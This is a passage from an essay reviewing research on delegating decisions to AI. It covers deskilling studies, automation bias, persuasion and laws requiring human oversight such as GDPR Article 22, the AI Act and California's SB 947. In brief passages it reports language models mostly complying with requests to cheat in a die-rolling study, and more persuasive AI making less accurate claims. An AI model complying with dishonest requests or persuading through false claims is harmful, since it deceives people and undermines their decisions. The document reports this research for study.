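| Paid to have the stranger choose | 27.1% | 9% |

When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, the average price fell by half, though 46.7 per cent of people would still pay something. Part of the original price may have been for keeping another person out of their affairs. If so, people might mind a machine's choice less than a stranger's, although a machine that weighs the options for someone is not much like a coin.

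The experiment does not show why people paid. Freundt and colleagues point out that a stranger's choice is as unpredictable to a participant as a coin toss, so someone who pays to choose may dislike leaving things to chance, and someone who pays to delegate may enjoy leaving things to chance. The sums were also tiny. Sixty-seven points were worth less than seven pence, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with Swiss students at higher stakes, the average price was about 0.22 francs and the median was zero.

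On the other hand, a choice between two lotteries calls for little judgement and expresses nothing about the person who makes it. It lacks nearly everything that Mill and Scanlon thought made choosing worthwhile, so it is mildly surprising that anyone paid to make it. People might pay much more to choose their own career, but nobody can work out how much from these figures.

### Strangers, programs and small adjustments

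Research on whether people will rely on machines began with evidence that they are too reluctant to do so. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

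Three years later they reported a remedy. They asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test and paid them more for accurate predictions. People could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model they knew was imperfect. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged, only about a third chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentile points, about three-quarters did. In a second experiment, letting people adjust predictions by only two points worked about as well.

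*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* explains the result as a preference for authorship, meaning that people want some part in producing the outcome. This fits the two-point result better than a wish to correct the model's worst errors, because a change of two points corrects hardly anything. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes that a power to adjust will protect people's autonomy. If such a small power satisfies people, an institution could offer it while the machine decided nearly everything.

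In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published results that seemed to contradict algorithm aversion. They asked people to make estimates, such as the weight of a man in a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This effect, which they called algorithm appreciation, was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with experience of forecasting.

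The two findings are compatible if people often trust a machine's advice but want to keep the final say. Logg and colleagues mostly studied decision support, where participants still gave the final answer. Dietvorst and colleagues' strictest condition was closer to machine decision-making, although participants had chosen it.

These experiments all predate today's AI systems, and *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people are reluctant to use machine decisions by default. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (2025), Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf had the same participants decide separately whether to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent distrust of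 AI may be a more general wish to decide for oneself. Overconfidence could produce the same pattern, however, because someone who hears that an agent outperforms most people may still believe that it doesn't outperform her.

How the program chooses also seems to matter. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research at a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people could delegate choices between lotteries. Most were happy to use an algorithm that picked whichever lottery paid more on average. Noticeably fewer would use one designed to infer their preferences from their earlier choices and pick accordingly. This is unexpected if people mainly want outcomes that match their preferences. They may have doubted that the second algorithm could predict their preferences, or disliked having a program do so. A machine that really could predict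 what someone would choose might overcome the doubt, but not the dislike.

### Which decisions people want to keep human

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants generally preferred a human to make moral decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well. This was partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel, which is close to Susienka's reason for denying that a machine can bear the weight of a decision. They objected less when the machine only advised. Bigman and Gray did these studies before most people had held a conversation with a computer, and beliefs about what machines can think or feel may have changed since.

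More recent surveys show the same unease about some decisions and much less about others. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the spread of AI into everyday life worried them more than it excited them, and most wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives. About two-thirds thought AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three-quarters said the same about advising people on their faith. About seven in ten would let it play some part in searching for fraud in benefit claims, though few respondents were likely to be waiting for a benefit payment that an algorithm might stop.

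*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. They rated how much of various everyday tasks they would hand to an AI agent that could do the whole task, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Across all answers, 15 per cent favoured handing over the entire task and 16 per cent none of it. Many people wanted the agent to do most of the work and then check with them. One would let it find a time for an appointment but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming".

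Trust was the best predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With other factors held constant, someone who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted to delegate 0.47 points more, while someone one point more worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate only 0.08 points less. A decision's effect on long-term well-being or identity made no clear difference, although Raz's ideal of being the author of one's life suggests that people would guard such decisions most closely. Perhaps people trust machines less when their identity is at stake, so the measure of trust already includes some of that concern. Otherwise, the survey suggests that many people would delegate more if they came to trust the agents.

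People may also want control to protect their jobs. The same paper describes a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. A bookkeeper who wants to stay involved may enjoy using her judgement, or may expect to lose her job if the software can do the work alone.

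### How it feels to be judged by a machine

The people in these studies mostly made decisions about their own money or tasks. A defendant or a job applicant is in a different position, because someone else decides about them, with or without a machine.

For *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked participants to read about decisions that either a manager or an algorithm had made about a worker. They thought the algorithm was as fair as the manager when it assigned tasks or drew up schedules, but less fair when it screened job applicants or evaluated someone's work. The algorithm's decisions in those last two cases also aroused more negative feelings than the manager's. Some participants said it was dehumanising for a machine to evaluate a person. In a 2023 Pew survey, 71 per cent of Americans opposed letting AI make the final decision in hiring.

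The participants in Lee's study were imagining a worker's situation, and people who have been refused a job may care more about the refusal than about who made the decision. Feelings are also an uncertain guide to whether an algorithm has wronged someone. A man may feel insulted by an automatic speeding fine even though everyone else is fined in the same way. Susienka could accept that people will get used to machine decisions and still object to those decisions, because on her view an insurer's system can wrong a patient who doesn't feel insulted. Evidence about how people react matters more to Scanlon's point about standing, because whether a choice marks someone as less than competent depends largely on how people see that choice.

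### From a preference to a value

The experiments are fairly good evidence that many people want to make decisions themselves for reasons beyond money. Mistrust and overconfidence probably explain much of the reluctance to use machines outside the laboratory. Habit may too, since someone who has always done her own taxes may never have considered an alternative. But none of these easily explains why people would pay to choose between two lotteries they like equally.

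The fact that people value deciding doesn't show that deciding is good in itself, because people can want things that do them no good. Someone who pays to pick between two equally attractive lotteries may be wasting her money. If her payment proves that deciding is good for her, then the payments of the 27 per cent who preferred the stranger prove that deciding is bad for them. A defender of Mill would probably say that those people are missing something. She may be right, but if people can be wrong about the value of choosing, she can't treat the 54 per cent as proof of her view.

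A low price for the right to decide is no more conclusive about its value than a high one. Suppose a country let people sell their votes, and most sold them for the price of a meal. The sellers might be reasonable, since one vote hardly ever changes a result, but it would not follow that self-government is worth only one meal per citizen. Prices also depend on what people can afford. A cleaner may offer less than a banker for a say over her working hours because she needs the money more, even if the say matters more to her.

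The prices in these experiments also measure only what deciding is worth to the person who decides, so they are not evidence of what a human judge is worth to the defendant or the public.

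## Whether delegation weakens people's capacity to decide

Some arguments for keeping decisions with people depend on the prediction that people who stop making decisions will get worse at making them. Mill compared judgement to a muscle, and Susienka expects people's capacities to decline when they outsource hard decisions. Boudreaux adds that people who have lost their skills may be unable to take a decision back from a machine. These are claims about cause and effect, so experiments can test them.

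How well people perform with AI is the wrong thing to measure. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates it from what they can do alone. Let *K₀* be a person's unaided ability before a period of using AI, and *K₁* her unaided ability afterwards. The change is

*ΔK = K₁ − K₀*.

A student who hands in excellent essays with a chatbot's help may have a *ΔK* of zero or less. AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but don't measure *ΔK*. Most experiments that do measure it have involved a thousand people or fewer.

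A person could also lose autonomy while keeping her abilities, if she stopped using them or used them to serve values she had picked up without noticing. Showing this would require different evidence from showing that her abilities had weakened.

### Doctors who switch the AI off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI programs that mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who get used to this help become worse at finding adenomas without it. This would be deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse.

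Four Polish clinics introduced such a program at the end of 2021 and from then on switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 after it.

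The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and they suspect that doctors who rely on the program become less focused and motivated when they have to look for themselves. But the clinics' work also changed over the same period, because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022. The clinics took more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find. If the doctors were hurrying, they would have found fewer adenomas even without losing any skill.

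One of the study's figures fits this explanation. With the program on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. The difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors lost more skill in three months than the program could make up for, or the patients or the workload changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar program. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the program and 27.2 per cent after they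 stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the program. Their trial has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

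In both countries, the program was decision support that only pointed things out to doctors, who still did every examination themselves. By contrast, if a court makes a risk score binding, its judges stop assessing defendants altogether, perhaps for years. Neither study shows how much of their skill at assessment would remain.

### Students who lose their tutor

Someone who delegates early may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students. The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with textbooks and notes alone. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used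 the same model but gave hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The model is now old, but a newer one that gives more reliable answers would be at least as easy to rely on.

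Adults show a similar pattern over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments online. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some had a chatbot beside the problems that would give them the answer if they asked. Then the chatbot disappeared, and everyone tried three more problems alone. These are the results for those last three problems:

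| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. When the researchers screened everyone with an unaided pretest instead, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

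In the improved experiment, people who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Asking for answers may not account for the whole gap, because some of the people who did so may have been less keen to begin with. Keenness probably explains why people who had a chatbot and ignored it solved 89 per cent, while people who never had one solved 77 per cent. Those two groups had practised in much the same way, so the chatbot can hardly explain the difference between them.

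The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and the test followed immediately. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may just have lost patience once they no longer had help. Fan describes a longer trial by André Barcaui, in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower.

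Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session with AI raised students' later unaided test scores by about a quarter more than a session without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. According to Fan, the gains went mainly to students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to produce text lost their advantage when they no longer had it. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them, but never did the task for them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, a very large effect for a training exercise.

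Cause and effect are harder to tell apart outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines records from an online maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse in supervised tests on problems that AI can easily solve, compared with problems that are hard for AI, but they did better on the easily solved problems in unsupervised tests. Cheating explains the contrast well, which suggests that the students knew less than their unsupervised scores implied. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users but not among those on elite contest rosters. Strong programmers may use AI in ways that teach them more, or they may have learned the basics before they had access to it.

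### Skills worth losing

Few adults regret that calculators have weakened mental arithmetic. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept that a programmer who gets worse at writing code alone may have lost nothing important if she achieves more with AI than she could before. They are concerned with "domain-specific autonomy", a person's capacity to govern her own actions within one area of skill. She can lose some of it in one area and keep it everywhere else, and giving it up in a minor task may help her achieve larger goals. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions than the ability to carry them out.

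It also matters whether someone still needs the skill to check the machine or take over from it. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals who relied on decision support reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. A professional who has forgotten what a customer can afford will have trouble recognising bad advice about that customer. Buijsman and colleagues also cite research in which doctors who had relied on AI became less confident in their own diagnoses, which they count as a loss of competence. But the lower confidence may be justified if the AI diagnoses better than the doctors do.

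Whether people keep a skill can depend on how an institution divides the work. In a breast screening study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and a program read each scan, and screening found more cancers than with the usual two radiologists. The radiologist never saw the program's result first, so she practised her skill on every scan. Buijsman and colleagues prefer arrangements like this to ones in which a person's main job is to correct a machine.

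### Following advice that is wrong

People can also stop using an ability they still have. Automation bias is psychologists' term for accepting a machine's suggestion despite good grounds to doubt it. In a 2023 experiment in Germany, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

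Training may not prevent this. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate mistakes. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those whose recommendations were all correct. Because the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, part of the gap may reflect help that the other doctors missed.

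Trials like these can make sensible people look gullible. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a program is right in 90. If she always follows the program, she will repeat its ten mistakes, but she would have made twenty on her own. An experimenter who plants errors in half the cases makes the program less accurate than she is, without telling her.

Buijsman and colleagues would reply that a user should be able to tell when to follow an AI system. They compare AI with older equipment. Radiologists learn that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient breathes at the wrong moment, and they can see when this happens. Most AI systems give no such warning, and may report just as much confidence when they are wrong. The user therefore feels that the work is going smoothly even when her decisions no longer serve her aims. On this view, she loses some autonomy straight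 away, before she loses any skill.

Studies have so far found that people who receive explanations of a machine's output are no better at rejecting its wrong answers. Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings instead, such as an alert to the doctor when a patient is unlike those in the program's training data. One American system uses prescription records to flag patients who may be addicted to opioids, and it counts painkillers prescribed for their pets. A note that a vet had written the prescription would give the doctor a reason to ignore the flag. Buijsman and colleagues admit that evidence for such warnings is still lacking.

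### Values that change unnoticed

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI can change a person's aims as well as weaken her ability to pursue them, which would threaten authenticity. People's values change throughout their lives, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. But if a program changes someone's values in a way she can't detect, she can't judge whether the change suits her, or accept or reject it.

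Those who argue that delegation weakens people's capacity to decide draw mainly on two experiments. In the first, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI system. Participants made the errors the system steered them towards, and kept making them after it was gone. In the second, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both the participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

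Neither experiment shows anyone's values changing over time. Misreading an image is a mistake about facts, and an opinion about social media expressed just after writing about it may not last. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating a gradual drift in values based on early evidence. Newspapers and friends also influence people without their noticing, so unnoticed influence alone cannot make a value inauthentic, unless hardly anyone has authentic values.

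The hypothesis still deserves attention, because such a change would be hard to reverse. A doctor who has lost a skill can practise it again. But a judge who works with risk scores for ten years might come to care more about preventing crime and less about what jail does to defendants. Taking the scores away would not restore her earlier view. She might sincerely say that she had grown wiser, and neither she nor anyone else could easily tell whether she was right.

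### Persuasion and everyday advice

Machines can also be used to change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A person can be persuaded without being manipulated. A donor who hears accurate facts about a charity and still approves of her gift a month later has used her judgement, even if a machine chose the facts. But an earlier study led by Hackenburg, which tested political arguments from 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If someone changes her mind because of a false claim, her decision lacks authenticity, like that of the employee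 whose boss lied about the company's finances.

People also ask machines to influence them. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. They found a severe risk in fewer than one in a thousand, and the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives and appeared to send them word for word. Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than others.

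Anthropic studied its own product with its own tools, and it saw only the conversations, so it couldn't measure what happened to users later. Even at the low rate it found, a service with ten million conversations a day would have up to ten thousand severe cases daily. The favourable ratings support the theoretical argument by Mitelut and colleagues that a system can please people while reducing their control over their lives. But someone who has a chatbot write a difficult message may have thought hard about what she wanted to say, and the study cannot distinguish her from someone who didn't know what to say.

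### Cheating through a machine

A person who delegates may also feel less responsible for what follows. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in a 2025 article in *Nature*, using a game in which participants rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When people reported their own rolls, about 95 per cent were honest. Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. About three-quarters were honest when they had to give it explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll, but fewer than 16 per cent were honest when they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

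The most likely explanation is that setting a goal lets people profit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. In Susienka's terms, nobody bears the moral weight of the false report. Köbis and colleagues also gave human agents and language models instructions to cheat. The people often refused plainly dishonest requests, while the models mostly complied. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

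The large difference between rules and goals shows that the machine's design matters a great deal. A tax program that made its user enter each figure herself would probably tempt her less to cheat than one that offered to "maximise the refund". The experiments measured only how people behave while they are delegating. The same people might be perfectly honest the next time they reported a roll themselves, and the experiments did not test whether years of cheating by proxy would make someone more willing to cheat in person.

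### From particular skills to agency as a whole

There is fairly strong evidence that people often learn particular skills less well when they let AI give them the answers than when they work them out themselves. The evidence is much weaker for adults who already know how to do the work. No experiment has shown a decline in agency as a whole. Fan concludes that existing research supports no claim about whole populations in either direction.

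A decline in one skill doesn't have to weaken a person's general ability to make decisions. A doctor who gets worse at spotting polyps is no less able to choose where to live or how to vote. If losing skills to machines reduced agency in general, people who grew up with calculators and satellite navigation should be noticeably worse at running their lives, and there is little sign that they are.

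AI may differ from a calculator because people can use it for nearly everything, including advice about a marriage. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effects could spread because people who are used to instant answers may find unaided effort harder to bear and give up sooner. Persistence is useful for almost every kind of decision, so losing it would be more serious than losing skill with fractions. But their participants gave up on exercises much like those they had just done with AI, and nobody tested whether they also gave up sooner on something unrelated. Surveys have linked heavy use of AI with weaker critical thinking, though people who dislike thinking hard may simply use AI more.

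To find out, Fan proposes following people who agree to share their AI conversations, testing them regularly without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. To measure agency as a whole, the tests would also have to cover decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to change careers, where it is hard to define doing well.

Even if the worst predictions about deskilling were right, they would support a narrower conclusion than Mill's or Susienka's. Airline pilots who mostly rely on the autopilot keep up their skills by practising without it. A court could likewise have its judges decide every tenth case without seeing the risk score and let the machine decide the rest. If that kept the judges capable of taking over, deskilling would be a reason to have them decide some cases for practice, but not all of them.

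## Whether a human in the loop protects what matters

Letting judges decide every tenth case would maintain their skills but would not help the defendants in the other nine. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to put a human in the loop, someone who must approve a machine's output or can override it. This seems to combine the machine's accuracy with human judgement, but how much it protects people depends on what that person can do.

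### Europe's rule against purely automated decisions

A French law of 1978 forbade courts to base a ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of them, and France still has this rule. Officials and companies could use such profiles, but not as the only basis for a decision. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, trace how the European Union took up the French approach in 1995 and kept it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. They justify restricting machine decisions, even ones that may be faster and more accurate than human decisions, on the grounds that European constitutions rank human dignity, the rule of law and due process above efficiency.

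Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A loan applicant may therefore have only a right to reach a human after the decision is made. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

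The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could pay someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities responded with guidelines that count a human reviewer only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud. The court found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in those decisions.

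Companies can also split a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. When a rejected applicant asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave only general information and maintained that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the bank usually can't explain the score and the agency would not have to. Much like the distinction between machine decision and decision support, the ruling depends on how much the score actually influences the outcome, but it doesn't settle how much influence makes a score a decision.

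### The AI Act and California's firing law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty to build systems that people can oversee. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and courts. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. It does not require a person to approve every output. But the Act's preamble, which guides courts without binding them, states that in the justice system "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

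Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated employment decisions, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). It would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as discipline and firing (National Law Review, 2026, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). On 30 September 2026, he signed a narrower bill, SB 947. From 1 July 2027, it forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 947*). If they rely on it "primarily", a person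 must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a notice explaining this. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate.

Corroboration may require very little, because the reviewer can use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse program recommends firing Dana for packing too slowly. A manager could open the log, see the same low figure and confirm the recommendation without asking whether Dana's scanner was broken. An earlier version of the bill called for an "independent investigation" by a person (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947*, 2026), but the final law does not.

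National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law leaves "primarily" undefined, creates no separate right for employees to sue and sets a penalty of only $500 per violation. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

### What states have agreed about weapons

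Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a list of elements for a possible instrument. The list includes a requirement of human control and judgement, according to the group's chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

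States interpret that requirement very differently. Russia told the meeting that human control matters but that each state should choose its form. Türkiye said the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had made major last-minute changes to the text.

The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of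 binding treaty* (2026) explains, and 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a deal.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants more than human control. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ban would largely meet the objection that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, while still allowing systems that shoot down missiles.

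### Control with nobody in the loop

Campaigners against these weapons made "meaningful human control" their demand, but the phrase had no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls what she does if her action comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

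- **Tracking:** its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use can understand what it is able to do and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

By this definition, having a human in the loop is neither sufficient nor necessary. A soldier who fires a missile whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but his reasons make no difference to where the missile goes. An airbag inflates without anyone's approval, yet it can meet both conditions if it goes off in dangerous crashes and its engineers understand and answer for what it does.

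The court's binding risk score might fail the tracking condition. If the system counts missed court dates regardless of the reason, it can't respond to a defendant's stay in hospital, which the court would consider relevant. A better system could take this into account, and the officials who set the cut-off could satisfy the tracing condition. The court would then have meaningful human control even if no judge reviewed any case.

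That would answer Wiener's concern about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and it would give the public someone to hold responsible. It would not satisfy Susienka, because the officials would have taken responsibility for a general rule, but nobody would have considered what jail would do to this defendant. The tracking condition also depends on whose reasons count. A benefits system could respond perfectly to a minister's wish to save money while ignoring the claimants' need to pay rent.

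### Overseers who can't oversee

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed officials' freedom to depart from a program's advice, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty systems, because an overseer seems to guard against the faults and can be blamed for missing them.

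Part of the evidence comes from an experiment that Green published with Yiling Chen in 2019. They asked people recruited online to predict how risky defendants were, with a risk score to help them. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate the score was. The score also raised their predictions of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. The participants were not judges, who have training and face consequences for their rulings.

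In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas and two colleagues, reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The program may have been nearly always right, but clerks would also leave nearly every result alone if they had little time and feared their supervisors' disapproval.

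Kentucky's judges did exercise real control over bail decisions. A 2011 law required them to consult a risk assessment first and recommended releasing most defendants without a money payment, but it let them override the recommendation. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose at first, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, so their discretion made outcomes less equal.

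Green wants governments to justify oversight before they rely on it. An agency would have to show that a program suits the decision and that the proposed human role works in practice, then submit both claims to public review. This is sensible, though a fair test would also compare the program with officials working alone. Green's proposal would still allow oversight that works. A court could copy the breast screening study by Dembrower and colleagues and have the judge record a provisional ruling before she sees the score. She might still change her ruling too readily, but she would have her own view to compare with the score.

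### The decisions before the final decision

Even a careful judge can only decide based on what she sees. The blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools for government, argues in *Does the human still make the decision?* that automating the earlier steps of a decision narrows the last one. His example is a public consultation in which thousands of people comment on a proposed policy. Officials used to read the replies and label their main themes, and an AI system can now do this for them. But choosing the themes takes judgement, and the choice influences which policies later seem reasonable. A minister may then make the final decision herself, but from options that the labelling has already narrowed. Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of influence agenda control.

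The same could happen in court if a program condensed each defendant's forty-page file to a single page and, in one case, left out an employer's letter offering the defendant a job. The judge could study the page carefully, be free to reject the program's recommendation and still never learn about the letter. Laws that cover only "solely" automated decisions would probably not apply, because a person made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling comes closer because it covers an earlier step, but it concerned a score that largely settled the outcome, and a summary need not favour any particular result.

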